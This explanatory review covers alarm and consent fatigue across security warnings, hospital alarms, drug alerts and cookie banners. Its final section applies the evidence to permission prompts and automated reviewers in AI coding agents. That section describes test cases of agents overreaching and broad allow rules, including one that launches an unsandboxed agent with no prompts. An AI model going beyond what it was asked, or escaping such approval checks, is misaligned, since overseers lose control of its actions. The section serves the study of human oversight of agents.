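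The researchers then tested a browser warning in an online experiment and found that showing it when users were less busy reduced the problem. Schneier, in *Research on the Timing of Security Warnings*, repeats the university's summary that up to 90% of users disregard warnings that appear at haphazard times, such as while they are typing or watching a video.

People who use coding agents often do other work while the agent runs, so its prompts tend to interrupt them. This interference might help explain why people in Anthropic's test missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

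Approval requests from agents should be easier to time well than many warnings. Jenkins and colleagues recommend holding important but non-urgent messages until a better moment. Approval requests are usually not urgent, because the agent hasn't acted yet and waiting only delays the work. But the agent is idle until it gets an answer, and people waiting for results may prefer to be interrupted.

### New text in a familiar frame

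The scanner studies repeated the same warnings, whereas an agent's prompts contain a different command almost every time. The phone experiment suggests that this variety does not keep people reading. Its list of permissions changed from app to app and only the frame around the list stayed the same, but the catch rate still fell to 55%.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested whether people notice new text in a familiar dialog. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), they had people respond to the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately, according to the summary by Vance and colleagues. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), they varied how often people saw the dialog before the change, and more frequent exposure cut the share who noticed immediately to a third.

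The decline could well be steeper with agents than in the phone experiment. More than a third of the students' warnings listed a forbidden permission, so the students had regular reminders of what to look for, while a programmer may approve hundreds of harmless commands in a row. The students were checking for four phrases they had learned in advance, but a dangerous command can take any form. They also saw about five warnings a day, and a coding agent can send more than that in a few minutes. But a programmer has more reason to protect their own project than a student has to be careful about apps they installed for course credit.

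Random changes in appearance suit an agent's prompts poorly because they draw attention to harmless and harmful requests alike and don't help users understand what a script will do. In their 2017 report, Vance and colleagues recommend removing routine alerts and saving changes in appearance for important messages or for new information in a familiar message. An agent could highlight any part of a command, such as `--delete`, that differs from the commands the user has already approved.

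Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested dialogs that people couldn't dismiss until they had dealt with the key text, for instance by typing it out. These people noticed the change more often than people with an ordinary dialog, even after many repetitions. But typing takes time, so this suits only rare requests. It also directs attention only to the words being typed. A programmer who must type `login-redesign` before deleting that branch will probably notice if it is the wrong branch, but can still overlook that the command deletes the copy on the shared server.

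## Hospital monitor alarms and medication alerts

Careless students in the phone experiment risked only their course credit. Nurses and doctors also ignore a large share of the warnings they get, even though they have years of training in what the warnings mean and a patient can die if they miss one. Some hospitals have reduced the number of warnings and measured the effects.

### Why most bedside alarms are false

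In an intensive care unit, a monitor beside each bed tracks the patient's heart, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. The monitor raises an alarm if a measurement such as the heart rate stays outside its limits for a few seconds. It also raises one if its software detects a dangerous rhythm in the electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. Other alarms report technical faults, such as a loose electrode.

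Monitor software often mistakes harmless signals for dangerous ones. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) shows seven ECG traces from one patient at the same moment. Six look like a potentially deadly rhythm, but the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. A movement such as toothbrushing probably caused the misleading traces.

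*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that manufacturers deliberately set alarms to go off too easily. This makes sense because answering a false alarm takes a nurse a minute or two, while a patient whose heart stops unnoticed may die.

Even a very accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms, because emergencies are so rare. The share of alarms that are true is called the positive predictive value:

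true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 short stretches of heartbeat, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches 99 of the dangerous stretches and raises false alarms for 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones. That makes 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9% of alarms are true (the monitor's positive predictive value). Halving the false alarm rate would still leave about five out of six alarms false. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that asks about every action that might do harm.

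### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month.

| Type of alarm | Number in 31 days |
|---|---|
| Heart rhythm | 1,154,201 |
| Measurement outside its limits | 612,927 |
| Technical | 791,632 |
| All | 2,558,760 |

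The hospital had set most of these alarms to appear only as text on the screen. The other 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six kinds that the hospital considered important enough to be audible, and found that 88.8% were false. A single patient with an unusually weak ECG signal accounted for 5,725 of the alarms, but even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites other research that found false-alarm rates between 86% and 99.5%.

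Many true alarms were not actionable either, meaning they didn't warrant special attention or treatment. Of the 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, 502 were true. One patient, whose implanted device ended each episode by itself, accounted for 334 of those. Only 12 of the remaining 168 lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

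About one in 320 ventricular tachycardia alarms called for treatment. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding the alarm would eliminate nearly all the others but also delay help for the patients who needed it most. Drew and colleagues consider a 30-second wait too extreme. A 10-second wait would have removed 85% of the 168 true alarms.

Other false alarms could have been avoided without that trade-off. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, a heartbeat was visible in at least one of the seven traces, but the software didn't use them all. Another patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the alarms for an irregular rhythm the staff already knew about, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that monitors should detect such patterns and offer the nurse a new limit.

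### Slower responses after more alarms

Alarm fatigue drew wide attention in 2010, when a patient at a prestigious American hospital died after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related incidents that hospitals had reported between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty ended in death. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number was probably higher. The count also includes alarms that staff had switched off or set wrongly, so it doesn't measure deaths from inattention alone. The commission then told hospitals, in a safety goal, to make alarm safety a priority, identify their most important alarms and have policies for managing them by 2016.

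The direct evidence that more alarms slow nurses down was limited. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) found 24 observational studies of monitor alarms, in which the share of actionable alarms ranged from under 1% to 36%. Only two of the studies tested whether nurses who had faced more alarms took longer to respond.

Voepel-Lewis and colleagues (2013) measured how quickly nurses responded to alarms on an adult ward. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. But they were fastest, at 42.3 seconds, with the patients in between, and the number of false alarms had no detectable effect on response time.

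Bonafide and colleagues (2015) observed 5,070 alarms over 210 hours of patient care at a children's hospital. About 13% of the alarms in intensive care were actionable, compared with 1% on the ordinary ward. In both units, the more non-actionable alarms had gone off in the preceding two hours, the longer nurses took to respond. This resembles what drug researchers call a dose-response relationship, in which a larger dose has a larger effect.

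This finding is some of the best evidence that false alarms themselves do damage, but it has other possible explanations. Frequent alarms over two hours also interrupt nurses' work, and a nurse may be slow to respond because another patient needs help. A nurse who has just checked a child five times and found nothing wrong also has good reason to expect that the sixth alarm is false. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the number of false alarms at random.

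A later study, Bonafide, Localio and Holmes's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), found that nurses took more than 10 minutes on average to respond to alarms. Fewer than 1% of those alarms were actionable, so the average is weak evidence of how fast the nurses would reach a child in danger.

Surveys are less helpful, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue and people may not notice it in themselves. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital in early 2024. Those who worked more than eight days a month reported about as much alarm fatigue as those who worked fewer. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some participants said useless alerts tired them less because they had stopped relying on the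 alerts. Such people could report little fatigue on a questionnaire and still miss an important alert.

Newer technology has not solved the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from monitoring systems, including wearable sensors. The alerts' effects were mainly negative in 30 studies and positive in 14. Some staff ignored the alerts, and some hospitals switched them off because earlier experience had shown that nurses couldn't keep up.

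### Matching responses to the odds

Laboratory experiments can control how many alarms are false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted 138 students with alarms during a demanding task. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all the alarms or none.

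If most alarms are false and people can't tell which ones are true, they will be right less often by matching their response rate to the share of true alarms than by ignoring every alarm. When 25% of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random 25% of them is right 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% of the time, while someone who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. But ignoring them all means missing every emergency, and matching means missing three-quarters of them. When dangers are rare, matching offers hardly any protection.

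*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) found that average response rates can hide differences between people. In the study, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were correct 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the student. When 10% of alarms were correct, students responded to about 16% on average, as if they were roughly matching their response rate to the alarms' accuracy. But of the 35 students whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

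Manzey and colleagues then let a new group of 80 students check whether an alarm was true. The check took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer, but students had to stop their other work to do it. Students whose alarms were correct only 10% or 30% of the time checked almost every one and made the right decision 98% and 95% of the time, respectively. Only two of these 32 students still ignored more than half of their alarms in the second round. Students with more reliable alarms did worse because they followed many alarms without checking.

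Checking took time away from the students' other task. Where half the alarms or fewer were correct, students who could check completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 for those who couldn't. When Manzey and colleagues made the check take about 14 seconds, only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Adding another task did affect how students responded.

So a high rate of false alarms doesn't necessarily lead people to ignore alarms if they can quickly check which ones are true. Permission prompts seldom allow such a quick check, because a programmer may have to read a whole script to learn what a command will do. The students were also paid for each correct decision, and their sessions lasted under an hour, so they had little time to get bored with checking.

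### Missing rare targets

People who do look carefully can still miss things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images, a rough imitation of luggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and answer "no" more readily.

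Fleck and Mitroff challenged this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They argued that many of the misses happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. When they let participants correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009). They found that the effect persisted in harder searches that resembled real luggage screening, even when participants could correct their answers.

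The effect also appears among experts. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The second session was plainly a test, which may have made them more careful, but the gap is large.

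A programmer who reads every permission prompt could therefore still miss a larger share of the harmful ones as they become rarer. A short delay after each approval, to let the programmer cancel it, would help with accidental approvals but not with dangers they never noticed.

### Overridden prescription alerts

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software can warn of an overdose, an allergy or a dangerous combination with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Like a permission prompt, the alert appears just before the action, and one click is often enough to dismiss it.

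*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Override rates have remained high. At the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts about drug combinations.

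Van der Sijs started this research after doctors at a Dutch hospital admitted that they often overrode alerts without reading them. Even so, doctors in the reviewed studies overrode some types of alert more often than others, according to van der Sijs's 2009 thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, which reprints the review. At one hospital, they overrode 27% of alerts about serious overdoses but 93% of those about minor drug interactions. Elsewhere, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% over five years.

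Most overrides may well have been right. In two studies, reviewers judged more than a third of the alerts to be false. In one of them, they agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. Across three studies, between 2.3% and 6% of overrides preceded harm to the patient, but a different decision often wouldn't have prevented it. Of the two studies that examined this, one found no preventable harm and the other found it after 0.8% of overrides, or eight in every 1,000.

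It is less clear that doctors override more because they get more alerts. The 2006 review found no visible link between the two, although it had few studies to compare. In the study by Ancker and colleagues, clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they got more of them and more repeats, but they also seem to have stuck largely to their first decision. If they had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%.

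Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study with clearer signs of fading attention, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. More recently, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* described a study in which British nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those with fewer than 10. This looks like another dose-response relationship, but the evidence is partly self-reported, and the busiest nurses may also have had the sickest patients.

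### What happened when hospitals cut alarms and alerts

Boston Medical Center achieved one of the largest reductions in alarms when Whalen and colleagues (2014) widened the alarm limits on a cardiac unit and changed how urgent different alarms sounded. Two other studies in the *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* show how much results can vary.

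| Change | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Boston cardiac unit: wider limits, new urgency levels | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
| Children's ward: wider limits, delays, daily electrode changes, earlier end to monitoring | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed emergencies |
| Recovery room: blood-oxygen limit of 85% instead of 90% | 61% fewer alarms | Low oxygen for over a minute in 6% of patients instead of 2% |

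Only the recovery-room study assigned patients at random, and it found a downside. The other two each compared a single unit before and after several changes, and one unit may have too few emergencies to reveal a small increase in harm. In the San Francisco study, only 17 patients across all five units had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during the month.

Delaying alarms has a similar drawback. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms at a newborn unit in Kenya lasted 30 seconds or less, so a short delay would silence most of them. But the recovery-room researchers calculated that a 15-second delay would cut about as many alarms as the lower limit and would postpone the warning when a patient's oxygen suddenly dropped.

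Hospitals don't always agree on which alarms are unnecessary. A Boston hospital gave its most urgent alarm to accelerated ventricular rhythm, a fairly slow abnormal heartbeat, so that nurses would look at it. Drew and colleagues questioned this because guidelines recommend no treatment for that rhythm, and their own hospital made the alarm silent. They expected the change to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the total.

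It is much harder to tell whether staff paid more attention to the alarms that remained. The review gives results on the number of alarms and, for five of the eight studies that tried to reduce them, on patient safety. It doesn't report how quickly nurses responded afterward. In a small pilot, *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*, new default settings and routine training weren't enough to reduce alarm fatigue. Training had a modest effect in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, where the share of alarms that nurses handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after they received a manual.

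Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of medication alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterward. The rate could have fallen without pharmacists paying more attention. Out of 1,000 alerts, they would have overridden 930 and accepted 70. If the hospital then removed 500 alerts that everyone overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, and accept the same 70. The change still saved them the time they had spent dismissing irrelevant alerts.

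Doctors may also disagree about which alerts are useless. Van der Sijs asked doctors and pharmacists whether their hospital could safely turn off 24 frequently overridden alerts for everyone, and found few opportunities to do so. Labeling each alert with its level of seriousness left doctors better informed, but they overrode more alerts than before.

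## Licence dialogs and cookie banners

A company that shows a licence agreement or a cookie banner usually wants a quick yes, unlike hospitals and browser makers, which want people to heed their warnings. The company can design the request to get that yes, so a high approval rate can come from users who have stopped reading, from a layout that pushes them toward yes, or from both.

### Saying yes to anything that looks like a license

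Most people who install software have clicked through an end user license agreement (EULA), a long legal text above a button such as "I accept". People who refuse normally can't use the software. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell studied whether this experience affects how people respond to requests they are free to refuse. They showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, in 12 versions that differed in features such as the politeness of the request and the button labels.

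Users agreed less often when the dialog asked politely and made clear that they had a choice, although findings from social psychology had suggested the opposite. The more a version resembled an end-user licence agreement (EULA), the more readily users accepted it, and Böhme and Köpsell concluded that such agreements had trained them to accept blindly. Politeness seemed to have a small positive effect, but the drop in automatic acceptance outweighed it.

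People click "accept" as soon as they recognize a familiar box, because clicking has always brought them what they wanted and reading has brought them nothing. They have practiced this response many times, whereas in the brain scans, habituation meant that the response to a repeated warning grew weaker. Unusual wording makes some people stop and read, and some of those then refuse. The users had all chosen to install a privacy tool, so they probably cared more about their data than most people do.

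### Terms that nobody read

Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested how much people will accept without reading in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016). They invited 543 students to join a new social network, which didn't exist. Its terms of service, which Sovern quotes in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, required users to hand over their first-born child. Another clause allowed the network to share users' data with the National Security Agency.

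According to Newser's *Study Finds We Might Owe Microsoft Our Children*, 98% of the students noticed none of these clauses. Of the students, 399 didn't read the privacy policy at all, and the other 144 spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Ebert et al. (2021), in *Bolder is Better*, give the policy's length as 7,977 words. At 250 words a minute, reading all of it would take about 32 minutes, and a student could have read about 4% of it in 73 seconds.

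The students' agreement was uninformed, but it doesn't show that they would have accepted any term, however bad. No court would enforce the clause about the child, and people may skip such texts partly because they expect the law to protect them from the worst terms. Reading both documents properly would have taken about 45 minutes, and by Herley's reasoning about security advice, few social networks are worth that much time.

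*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) measured understanding with a quiz on a privacy policy, which participants took before deciding whether to consent. In some versions they could consent whatever their score, and 97.3% of those who scored below 80% did so. People in an experiment have little reason to refuse, but if nearly everyone who doesn't understand the terms still consents, consent isn't evidence of understanding. Three other versions made anyone who scored below 80% review the policy and retake the quiz. Like making people type out key text, this suits only rare requests.

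### How Europe came to ask about cookies

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the visitor's browser. Some keep visitors logged in or save their shopping carts, while others let advertising companies track visitors from site to site.

European data protection law has long relied on the idea that people should decide who uses information about them. *The role of consent in an algorithmic society* (Custers, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2022) traces this idea to the 1960s and notes that it assumes people make conscious, rational and free choices. French legislators left consent out of their 1978 data protection act because they expected it to be useless as a legal basis.

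The EU's rule on cookies comes from the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. Since a 2009 amendment, websites have needed consent before storing or reading anything on a visitor's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the visitor has asked for. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) links the amendment to copyright holders who had secretly put software on people's devices to detect piracy. In May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) raised the standard for consent, which must now be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and requires a clear action by the user. A pre-ticked box doesn't count, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

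*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports that the share of popular European websites with a cookie notice rose from 46.1% in January 2018 to 62.1% after the GDPR took effect. In a sample of 1,000 notices from August 2018, 95.8% initially showed either no options or only a button to confirm.

### How the layout changes the answer

Utz and colleagues tested different banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website between November 2018 and March 2019. Some banners listed categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, each with a checkbox. For some visitors the boxes were empty, and for others the website had ticked them in advance. The researchers compared their results with about three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies similar banners to other sites. The table gives the share of people who accepted everything, among those who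 either accepted or declined everything:

| | Boxes empty | Boxes ticked in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping website | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| Cookiebot's customers | 5.59% | 98.84% |

Many visitors to the shopping website ignored the banner, so the effect across all visitors was smaller. About 30% of visitors on phones and 10% of those on computers accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were empty.

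If people had considered each category, whether the boxes started out ticked should have mattered much less. Most seem to have pressed whatever button made the banner go away, accepting the website's settings as they did so. Visitors who responded typically took seven or eight seconds on these longer banners and four or five on simpler ones. In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 respondents who had clicked said they did so because the banner annoyed them, and 13 mentioned habit. Only 110 people took the survey, a tiny and probably unrepresentative fraction of the visitors.

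The default matters in the same way for an AI agent's approval gate. When an agent asks to delete a shared branch, an inattentive programmer who presses Enter loses the branch if the default is to approve, but loses only a few seconds if the default is to refuse, because they can tell the agent to try again.

To measure how common one-sided layouts were, Nouwens and colleagues collected the banners of 680 popular British websites in September 2019. Each site used a banner from one of five leading suppliers. Half had no button to reject everything, and only 12.6% made rejecting as easy as accepting. On 56.2% of the sites, optional boxes were already ticked. The typical banner that named the companies involved listed 315 of them. Only 11.8% of sites met all three of the basic legal requirements the researchers checked: a clear action by the user, refusal as easy as acceptance, and no boxes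 ticked in advance.

They then had 40 people in the United States install a browser extension that added consent requests to the websites they normally visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the share who accepted by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting detailed choices on the first page lowered that share by 8 to 20 points. But people selected particular purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers, and 93.1% of interactions never went beyond the first page.

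The participants were mostly young and well educated, and many came through a computer science mailing list, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. A larger field experiment points to the same conclusion, though. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, found that hiding options behind an extra click was the most effective of the manipulative designs they tested. Even without these designs, users accepted all cookies more than half the time.

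### Habit or manipulation

A dark pattern is a layout that steers people against their own interests. To find out how much of the yes rate comes from dark patterns, researchers need to know what people do without them. Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, asked 228 people in Britain for their first impressions of eight news websites, each of which opened with a cookie request. The study tested three dark patterns: preselecting "agree", making its button blue, and adding an extra step to refusing. The eight websites covered every combination of these, including one with none.

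Participants agreed to 93.8% of the requests, and the dark patterns made no clear difference. Only 4% of participants changed their answer between websites. The requests mentioned no benefit from agreeing, and in 40% of cases people said they hadn't read the text at all. Graßl and colleagues suggest that everyday banners had conditioned people to agree, especially since many websites don't let visitors in unless they agree.

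This fits the learned habit of agreeing that Böhme and Köpsell described, but it doesn't prove that dark patterns are harmless. When nearly everyone agrees anyway, a dark pattern can change almost no one's choice. The participants also saw each page for only three seconds as part of a paid task, so they had little reason to worry about being tracked there.

In the second experiment, the researchers reversed the same designs to favor refusal and tested them on 255 new participants. This time people agreed only 53.2% of the time. Preselecting "do not agree" doubled the odds of refusing, and adding a step before "agree" multiplied them by about two and a half. Button color made no difference. Given the drop in agreement, roughly four in ten answers in the first experiment were probably not firm decisions to share data.

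Participants may not have thought any more carefully about the new answers. About as many as before said they hadn't read the request, and participants later misremembered 15.3% of their answers, compared with 2.6% in the first experiment. Some had probably clicked the usual button without noticing that it now meant no. A design that favors refusal protects inattentive people without making them more attentive.

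Habit explains why people answer so quickly, and the layout often determines which answer they give. These studies are weaker evidence about fatigue in the strict sense, because they didn't measure how each person's answers changed over repeated requests. The phone experiment with app permissions did, and is much better evidence that repetition itself makes people less careful.

### Can stricter rules weaken consent?

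Four years before the GDPR took effect, the Leiden University legal scholars Schermer, Custers and van der Hof (2014) warned in *The crisis of consent* that it could backfire. They argued that existing law produced "consent desensitisation", which undermined both privacy and trust. A stricter rule requires companies to ask explicitly where they could previously assume agreement. People then get more requests and give each one less thought, so their consent means less, even though companies can still cite it as permission.

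One possible alternative is the "fair transaction" model of the ethicists Miller and Wertheimer. Under this model, whether consent is valid depends more on whether the party asking for it treated the other person fairly than on what that person had in mind when agreeing. Applied to cookies, it would shift attention from the visitor's click to what the website does with the data.

*The security cost of cheap user interaction* (Böhme, 2011) gives an economic reason to expect too many requests. Each unnecessary request uses up attention that other requests need, but the sender doesn't bear the loss. Economists call this a negative externality, as when a factory pollutes a river that others use. Someone who sees ten banners a day and spends five seconds on each loses about five hours a year. No single website has much reason to save its share of this time, and none can stop the others from wasting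 people's attention. The developer of an AI agent is in a better position because it controls every prompt its agent sends.

The main reply is that websites have mostly not followed the strict rules. If only 11.8% of the banners in the British sample met even the basic requirements, people's behavior toward the rest is weak evidence of how well lawful consent would work. Nouwens and colleagues blame weak enforcement and want regulators to stop banner suppliers from offering illegal designs. Obar writes that he and Oeldorf-Hirsch came to hold service providers partly responsible for unread agreements because of how the providers design the request.

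The reply is right about which way people answer, since fairer layouts clearly produce more refusals, but it is weaker on attention. A lawful banner still interrupts people on every new website, and the argument in *The crisis of consent* doesn't depend on anyone breaking the law. When Nouwens and colleagues asked their 40 participants about their answers, 25 said these didn't fully match their ideal settings. Participants most often blamed the design of the requests, and their complaints included how often the requests appeared. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt the whole system of asking on each site. Better enforcement would make a careless click less harmful, but only fewer requests would reduce the demand on people's attention.

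### A legal limit on asking

In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed limiting cookie consent requests. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would let every visitor refuse cookies with a single click. A website couldn't ask again for the same purpose while a visitor's consent remained valid, or for at least six months after a refusal. Some uses would no longer require consent, including security and a website's own aggregate visitor statistics.

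People could also set their preference once in their browser, which would send it to websites automatically. Websites would have to respect it, except those of media companies, which the Commission exempted to protect the press's advertising income. The rules on browser preferences would start to apply later than the limits on asking again.

The proposal could become law only once the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had agreed on a text. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the aim of reducing consent fatigue, but objected strongly to another part of the package, which would narrow the definition of personal data.

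One-click refusal would probably change many answers, judging by the difference of 22 to 23 percentage points in the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues. But in 2019, regulators in some countries already considered it illegal for a banner to make refusing harder than accepting, and most websites used such banners anyway. A clearer rule will therefore achieve little without better enforcement.

The six-month limit helps most with websites that people visit often. Someone who refuses cookies on the same five sites every day could face 910 requests in half a year if the sites asked each time, and only five under the proposal. But a person who reaches three unfamiliar sites a day through a search engine would get about 546 requests either way. Most visitors to the German shopping website in the study by Utz and colleagues came from search engines and looked at a single page. A website has to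 recognize returning visitors to remember their refusal, so people who regularly delete their cookies may have to answer again.

Only the browser setting could spare people most of these first requests, but the exemption for media companies would leave many banners on sites that people read daily. Earlier attempts failed because cooperation was voluntary. Browsers could send a signal called Do Not Track to refuse tracking, but websites mostly ignored it. Nouwens and colleagues therefore argued that browser settings must be legally binding, and reported that advertising companies were lobbying against this in an earlier EU bill.

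Advertisers have good reason to worry about browsers that refuse by default, because most people would probably leave the setting alone, as they did with the empty boxes. People would be just as likely to keep a default of yes, but it would hardly count as consent, because they would have done nothing to give it. Even if they chose yes themselves, a single yes for every website and every purpose would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR, which requires consent to be specific and informed. The law sets no such conditions for a refusal, so people can give a general no in advance.

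## Permission prompts in coding tools and how users avoid them

Coding agents let users give general consent in advance, unlike the GDPR, which leaves little room for it. A programmer tired of prompts can tell the agent to stop asking about one command, a class of commands, or everything. By June 2026, most Claude Code users had done at least one of these.

### What the agents ask about

In Claude Code's original default, which Anthropic now calls Manual mode, the agent can read project files but must ask permission before most actions that edit a file, run a shell command or contact the network. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, such as a `git push` that deletes a branch. Anthropic estimates that a developer may have to answer dozens to hundreds of these prompts a day. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained of having to click something every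 10 seconds.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted area enforced by the operating system, and needs approval only to reach beyond it. In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). At that rate, a task of 200 actions would produce about 14 prompts, though the rate depends on the work and the settings. Claude Code's Manual mode probably prompts more often, because it also requires approval for ordinary edits.

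### Reading the approval rate

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. The share they refused therefore fell by more than half. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have proposed fewer bad actions. The tool was also gaining users quickly, so the two figures describe different groups of people.

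Even a 97% approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because nearly all the requests are harmless. OpenAI's Codex has an automated reviewer, a separate AI model that examines each request to leave the sandbox. It approved 99.1% of real requests, but refused 90.3% of the artificial cases in which Trębacz and colleagues had theAI overreach, or go beyond what the user asked for. The requests differ from Claude Code's, but a reviewer that is not subject to fatigue can evidently approve an even higher share than Claude Code's users do.

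To support its claim that people approve permission prompts by reflex, Anthropic compares the prompts with plans. Claude Code can write out a plan and wait for the user's approval before changing anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they do say no when they object to something. But people often reject a plan because they want it changed, and there is usually more than one reasonable way to do a job. A request to run a test seldom gives them a similar reason to refuse. The comparison therefore shows that people read plans, but it is much weaker evidence that they don't read prompts. To find out whether they do, somebody has to slip in a command known to be dangerous, as Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers.

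The 97% approval rate also covers only the prompts that people still see. Users most inclined to approve everything have the most reason to turn prompts off, and the most routine commands are the most likely to get standing permission. The remaining prompts should therefore come from riskier requests and go to more careful users, so a 3% refusal rate looks rather low.

### Three ways to stop the prompts

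The narrowest way to avoid prompts is to click "don't ask again" on one. According to Claude Code Playbook's *Permission Modes*, a third-party guide, this choice lasts indefinitely in that project's folder for a shell command, but only until the session ends for file edits.

Users can also write an allow rule, an instruction in a settings file that lets a type of action run without a prompt. The rule `Bash(npm test)` permits only the command that runs the project's tests. The rule `Bash(python:*)` permits every command that begins with `python`. This is much broader, because one line of Python code can delete files or start git and remove `login-redesign` from the shared server. Anthropic regards such rules as essentially equivalent to allowing any command.

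Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let Codex run any command that begins with `python` without a prompt. People who write such rules are probably thinking of their own scripts. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no prompts.

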